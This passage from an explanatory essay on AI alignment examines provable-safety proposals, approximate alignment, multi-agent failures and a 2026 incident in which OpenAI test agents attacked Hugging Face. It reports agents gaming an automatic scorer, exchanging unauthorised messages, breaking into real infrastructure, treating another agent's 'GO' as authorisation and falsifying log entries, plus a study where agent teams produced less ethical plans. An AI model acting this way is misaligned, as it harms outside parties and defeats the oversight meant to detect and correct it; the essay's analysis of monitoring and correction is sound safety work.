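where the αs are the five weights, *B* is the largest usefulness score and γ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. That margin is always less than α₄, while the required gaps make the sum in brackets more than 4.5α₄. It follows that γ must be below 0.1, whatever the weights. A reservoir system would have to care less than a tenth as much about next week as about this week. The limit on violations also grows by a factor of more than 10²⁵ over 26 rounds, so it says nothing useful about a season unless the errors are almost zero. A better proof might avoid this, but the present one is mainly a guarantee about single decisions.

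If an attacker can rewrite the system, the halting problem again rules out a general checker, but Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps remains practical. If that check relies on random trials, it can show only that violations are rare.

The guarantee also depends on who controls the switch. Nayebi shows that a corrigible system can still do more harm than good, and his proof of a benefit assumes an overseer who refuses approval whenever the evidence suggests that acting would be worse than not acting. In the valley, the company is the overseer, so if it approves a plan that dries up the river, a perfectly corrigible system carries it out. The town and the fishers could be given switches too, but then any of them could stop the harvest, and the residents would again be arguing about who should decide.

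### Whether proof is the only safe path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any task. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

Under one plan, powerful software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and secure hardware would not run software without one. An AI could write both the program and the proof, but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn those methods into ordinary programs that people can verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small success of this kind with addition, a task whose specification is already known. An automated tool extracted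 a program for adding numbers from a trained network, and researchers proved that it adds any numbers correctly.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that fits the axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a powerful AI may find. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But that proof could be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. The theorem also can't show that the description matches the machine.

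### Proofs about the physical world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticized this part of the plan. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats people worry about involve bodies, machines and societies that nobody can model precisely. He gave the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would run as designed. This didn't guarantee that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

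Dickson also objected that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that Dalrymple and colleagues aim to quantify the risk, not eliminate it. That reply defends their paper, but it works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of making harmful actions provably impossible.

The essay defending the approach offers sound overapproximation as an answer to the objection that nobody can measure the world completely enough. This means accounting for every outcome that could occur, even if that includes some that couldn't. Biology is a hard test. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to refuse any order that lacks a proof of safety, and Dickson thinks this would require simulating whole human bodies. The essay suggests checking only whether any protein a virus makes could let it enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies,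 a drawback the essay accepts for the sake of caution.

Even the simpler test may be beyond present science. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test would also establish only that a virus can't infect people, so a DNA sequence for making a poison might pass it.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. For the reservoir, the set might include a farmhand opening the canal by hand at night. If he can release more than the reserve, no program can guarantee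 the town's water. The engineers can restore the proof by leaving this possibility out, but the proof then assumes that no farmhand will do this. A model that allows more behaviours is more likely to be true but supports fewer guarantees. For systems that talk to people all day, there may be no model that is both broad enough to be true and narrow enough to support a useful guarantee.

Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one covered by the proof. Supporters propose cryptographic signatures and hardware that detects tampering, which make substitution harder but add assumptions about the hardware. A conditional guarantee also needs monitoring because its conditions can stop being true, though another reader of the same essay thought it pointless to plan for monitoring if one really had a guarantee.

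The two sides disagree less about where the approach could work. The essay recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other well-understood systems, but doesn't present it as promising for chatbots. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but says that writing the model and the specification, which comes first, is harder.

### Which collective goals can become specifications

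Some of the valley's goals translate into checkable rules better than others:

| What residents want | A rule engineers could check | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water for the town | At least 10 units a week enter the town's pipe | Whether the water is clean |
| Living fish | At least 20 units a week enter the river | Disease, heat and overfishing |
| Respect for the residents' vote | Releases match the winning plan | Whether the vote was fair |
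| No manipulation of residents | None that everyone accepts | Nearly everything |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk. Tegmark and Omohundro would also let secure hardware enforce the procedure for changing the rules, such as a vote. In both cases, people first have to agree on what the acceptable risk or the rules are.

Even a few rules can conflict. The town and the river together need 780 units over the season, not counting evaporation. With 2,600 in the reservoir, a system can satisfy both. If a dry winter leaves only 700, no policy can, and a good verifier will not certify any. The residents could rank the rules beforehand, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars, but a verifier could not choose the ranking for them. If the town comes first, 440 units remain for the river, enough for 22 weeks.

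In a normal year, the two minimums leave 1,820 units unassigned. A system could give all of them to the farm, send them down the river or leave them in the reservoir and still meet its specification. One could remove this freedom by requiring the AI to prove that its plan is the only one that meets the specification. The essay defending guaranteed safety proposes this to stop an AI from hiding messages in its choice among acceptable answers. For the valley, however, the specification would then have to settle every remaining conflict over the water.

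Proving that a system obeys a few prohibitions therefore doesn't prove that it is aligned with the valley's goals. The essay describes the approach as safety engineering, not as a solution to alignment in the ambitious sense. Since nearly everyone agrees that the town must have water, the prohibitions do secure part of what Korinek and Balwit mean by social alignment, and that part may matter more to a resident of the town than all the rest.

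Großmann warns that good behaviour by each system doesn't ensure good results when several interact. Suppose a second valley's reservoir feeds the same river, and engineers have proved that neither reservoir ever releases more than 100 units a week. If the river floods at 150, both systems can stay within their limits and still flood the villages downstream. To rule this out, the engineers would need a world model that includes both reservoirs, and the two valleys would have to agree on a limit for their combined releases.

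## Whether approximate alignment is good enough

Nobody can yet produce the kind of proof that protects the town's water for a chatbot or an agent built on one. Millions of people use these systems anyway, just as they rely on doctors and cars that sometimes fail. Approximate alignment may be good enough if the errors are rare and tolerable.

### Rare failures and frequent use

Suppose a chatbot fails on average once in a million uses. It will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. If the uses are independent, it still has about a 37% chance of getting through a million without failing, like the self-driving car on its million-mile test.

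A thousand failures in a billion conversations could still be a good record, since human advisers make mistakes far more often. When failures are independent, their total is also predictable. It would fall between 938 and 1,062 about 95% of the time, so the company could set money aside to compensate the people harmed.

Now suppose the failures have a common cause. The chatbot is safe unless the company releases a faulty update, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would make all billion uses fail. The average is still 1,000 failures, but the actual number is either zero or a billion. A million uses would almost certainly go well, but that would be little evidence of whether the next update is safe.

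Failures with a common cause are a serious concern in AI because so many people use copies of the same model. An attacker who finds one request that gets past the model's safeguards can reuse it as often as he likes. This is also why Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want agents with different objectives.

Even when failures are independent, a company needs about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. The tests must also resemble real use, including whatever attackers will try.

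A failure rate doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Suppose one reservoir system sends a town 9 units of water instead of 10 in one week out of 100. Another fails only once in 10,000 weeks, but it does so by emptying the reservoir at the start of a dry season, and the town loses its 260 units for the season. Over 10,000 weeks, the town would lose 100 units from the first system's 100 failures and 260 from the second system's single failure. The difference in harm is even greater than these totals suggest, because people can manage with slightly less water for a week but can't live for half a year without any.

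Großmann uses the point about repeated exposure to argue against the view that approximate alignment is good enough in practice. He grants that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but adds that one failure can affect many other systems if an AI copies itself, and that competition may favour systems that persist or perform well at the expense of alignment. These are good reasons to expect failures, but to show that the failures would be intolerable, he also needs to show that they would be severe or that people couldn't correct them.

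### When each system serves its owner and both owners lose

The failures described so far each involve a single system. Two systems can also cause harm together when neither has made a mistake, as with the two reservoirs that together flood a river, and the harm may fall on the systems' own owners.

Suppose two farming companies pump water from the same underground source, and each has an AI system that perfectly serves its owner. Each unit of water produces crops worth 1. Pumping lowers the water level, which makes all pumping more expensive. Assume each unit costs the total number of units pumped divided by 200. If both companies pump 50 units, each unit costs 0.5 and each company earns 25. The table shows what a company earns if each can pump either 50 or 70 units.

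| | The other pumps 50 | The other pumps 70 |
|---|---|---|
| This company pumps 50 | 25 | 20 |
| This company pumps 70 | 28 | 21 |

Pumping 70 earns more whatever the other company does, so both systems pump 70 and each owner earns 21 instead of 25. Each system has direct alignment, and giving either one a more accurate picture of what its owner wants wouldn't help.

The systems could agree to pump 50 each, but each owner would still gain by breaking the agreement. They would need a meter on each pump and a penalty for cheating. Großmann cites a similar proposal for AI agents that share computing resources. It would test whether rules, monitoring and sanctions prevent overuse and help the group recover from failures.

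An agreement between the companies might still hurt everyone else. If the underground water also feeds the river, the amount that is best for both companies may leave too little for the fish. Großmann says that alignment "does not compose", meaning that it has to be established separately for single systems, for groups of systems, and for the society around them. Even polite, lawful requests can add up to a social problem. Public offices can usually read every comment they receive because the effort of writing keeps the number down. If AI removes most of that effort, the offices may be overwhelmed without any system having broken a rule.

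### Teams built from one model

The two companies had conflicting interests, but a group can also behave worse than its members when they all work for the same client. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built from the same model. Their main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trained to follow a published constitution. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

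The researchers set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a plan for a client, with agents acting as managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The researchers based these tasks on real enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits. Pursuing the same goals had led another lender to a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending.

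In the other two tasks, a manager agent divided a programming job among several coding agents. One job was to recommend news articles and maximise views, where false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded the consultancy plans for business value and for adherence to the constitution's principles. Because such a grader might reward cautious wording, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' plans averaged 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' plans averaged 0.72. The teams scored higher on business goals.

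Single agents refused the work more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap. Single agents led by 2.92 points on the grader's original seven-point scale, and still led by 2.27 when refusals were left out.

The records of the agents' work suggest two reasons. First, because the task was divided, an agent making financial projections or searching the web usually considered only its own part and tended to overlook ethical limits that nobody had written into that part. Second, when some agents in the consultancy raised objections, others ignored them and left them out of later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent approved another agent's strategy for recommending as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

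The effect depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the newer model made teams and single agents more careful by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with two OpenAI models. One of those, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams.

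The researchers chose tasks that reward doing the wrong thing, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams go wrong. The single agents weren't perfectly aligned either. But a company that had tested only single copies of Opus 4.1 would have badly misjudged how a team of them would behave. Better training closed most of the gap in two settings but none of it in the third, so the company would have to test the team as well.

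### The attack on Hugging Face

Unlike Shen and colleagues' agents, which were supposed to work together, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work separately. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in closed environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

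The incident began with tasks that may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and one left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. Many began working on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They already had answers that would have passed, because the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

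On July 11, after one agent reported a first success in attacking Hugging Face, participation in the attack among agents using the message board rose from about 20% to over 90%. If each of the 533 agents active in that period had decided independently, with a 20% chance of joining, the chance of over 90% joining would have been practically zero. The agents were responding to the same news and to one another, and about 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model.

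Some agents also followed instructions from other agents. One agent paused, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI did find agents that declined to take part. When one agent asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But METR and Redwood Research found at most six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and no cases in which one did so.

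The agents' misbehaviour came partly from flaws in their own alignment, not only from their interaction. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. The company also thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of training agents to cooperate. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on a Fortune report, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found a further incentive in the scoring. An agent that admitted failure got the same failing score as one caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat.

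The incident therefore doesn't measure how much worse good agents behave in a group. But it shows that failures in copies of one model can be far from independent, especially when the copies can communicate.

### How much error people can accept

Roman Yampolskiy contrasts AI safety with cybersecurity. When hackers steal card numbers, a bank can issue new cards and improve its defences. But a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave people with no chance to recover. He therefore thinks that even one such failure is unacceptable, and that nobody can prevent them all.

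The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls human extinction from AI "a live possibility". In a statement that Großmann quotes, it says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The worry is that an AI system could foresee and prevent people's attempts to correct it if it were far more capable than they are. Approximate alignment in the first such system might then be no better than severe misalignment.

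Großmann objects that MIRI treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. He argues that alignment isn't well defined, that where it is defined it can't be guaranteed in general, and that achieving it wouldn't be enough to prevent social harm. He wants people to keep monitoring AI's effects on society, hold those who deploy it responsible, and strengthen institutions now instead of waiting for a solution that may never come. He doesn't conclude that alignment research is worthless.

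MIRI could accept most of this and still insist that developers must get alignment right before they build a system that people can't correct. Großmann's programme depends on people remaining able to notice harm and respond to it. As long as they can, his argument that alignment is never finished is a reason to keep maintaining it, as with any dangerous technology. Monitoring society won't help once people have lost that ability.

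In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) also rejects perfect alignment, and proposes instead that an agent's behaviour should be "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" for almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. He models this on bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information make decisions that are good enough. He argues that a useful general-purpose agent needs autonomy and creativity, which would also let it deceive and disobey. He concludes that people should expect no more from it than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

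This is a sensible description of how people treat one another, but both uses of "almost" in the definition allow serious harm. The townspeople outnumber the fishers so heavily that a system could be acceptable to 97% of the two groups combined and still ruin every fisher. Behaviour that is almost always acceptable can also include one catastrophe. The comparison with people has limits too, as Minai partly acknowledges. He expects advanced agents to out-think humans and thinks that what they learn could gradually erase their original good behaviour, in which case they might lose even bounded alignment.

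Defenders of gradual correction rely less on how good any one system is. Leike and colleagues thought it enough to be confident that each new system is more aligned than the last. According to Großmann, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions will continue to mediate the effects of AI. On this view, a company can release an imperfect system, then find and fix its faults, as the makers of cars and medicines have done. Großmann agrees about the role of institutions but replies that they will also adapt to AI, which may create new risks.

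### Whether people can notice and undo a mistake in time

These positions differ less about whether AI systems will make mistakes than about whether people will be able to correct them. Correction works if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the damage is permanent.

Suppose the fish below the dam can survive ten days without fresh water. If an inspector checks the river every week and can restore the flow within two days, a mistake lasts at most nine days and the fish live. If the inspector comes only once a month, or the system can falsify the inspector's readings, the fish may die even though the system makes no more mistakes than before.

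Reparable and irreparable errors also add up differently. A valley that loses a few tonnes of crops one year in ten can absorb the loss indefinitely. But if a system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing irreparable harm, the chance that it does so within a century is nearly 10%.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports the defenders of correction. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, two days after they gained control of its first servers. OpenAI's alarms went off on July 19, and by the next day the company had connected the activity to the attack. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or products. It later paused some training and changed its monitoring. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It adds that the instructions and software surrounding its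 public chatbot can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own estimates, made in hindsight, but they suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

The same events show how badly detection can fail. The first message between agents dates from May 12, 68 days before the alarm on July 19. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' messages, but the agents started again within days. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents spent nearly another week breaking into OpenAI's own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials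 and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Some of the harm may also be permanent. Agents copied private data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded.

It was hard to find out what had happened, even afterwards. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR and Redwood Research warn that these agents made errors, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though the investigators found only small tests, aimed at fooling the automatic scorer and not people.

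More recent reports don't settle the matter. In October 2026, Financiarul, again drawing on Fortune, put the number of similar incidents at over 100. It also reported that OpenAI had decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing security problems, and had suspended training of its most advanced systems. A company can evidently still stop development, but the repairs OpenAI announced in August hadn't ended the problems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that AI laboratories "can no longer guarantee" that agents will stay inside their test environments.

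In November, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate and that studying such incidents doesn't establish a rate for future catastrophes. One of the investigators took nearly the opposite view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

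Both can cite the same incident because people could still stop the systems involved. A hundred repaired failures are good evidence that people can repair failures of that kind, but weaker evidence about a system capable enough to hide its mistakes or resist correction, the case that worries Yampolskiy and MIRI. But neither of them can cite an observed case in which people permanently lost control, and an argument that this could happen doesn't show how likely it is.

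Developers can influence some of the times in the inequality by restricting what a system can change before somebody reviews it, or by responding faster when something looks wrong. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when nearly three days passed between the first message on the rebuilt board and the breach. Half an hour may be too long for systems that act much faster. OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdown in severe cases, which would remove the human delay but make everyone depend on the monitor detecting the mistake.
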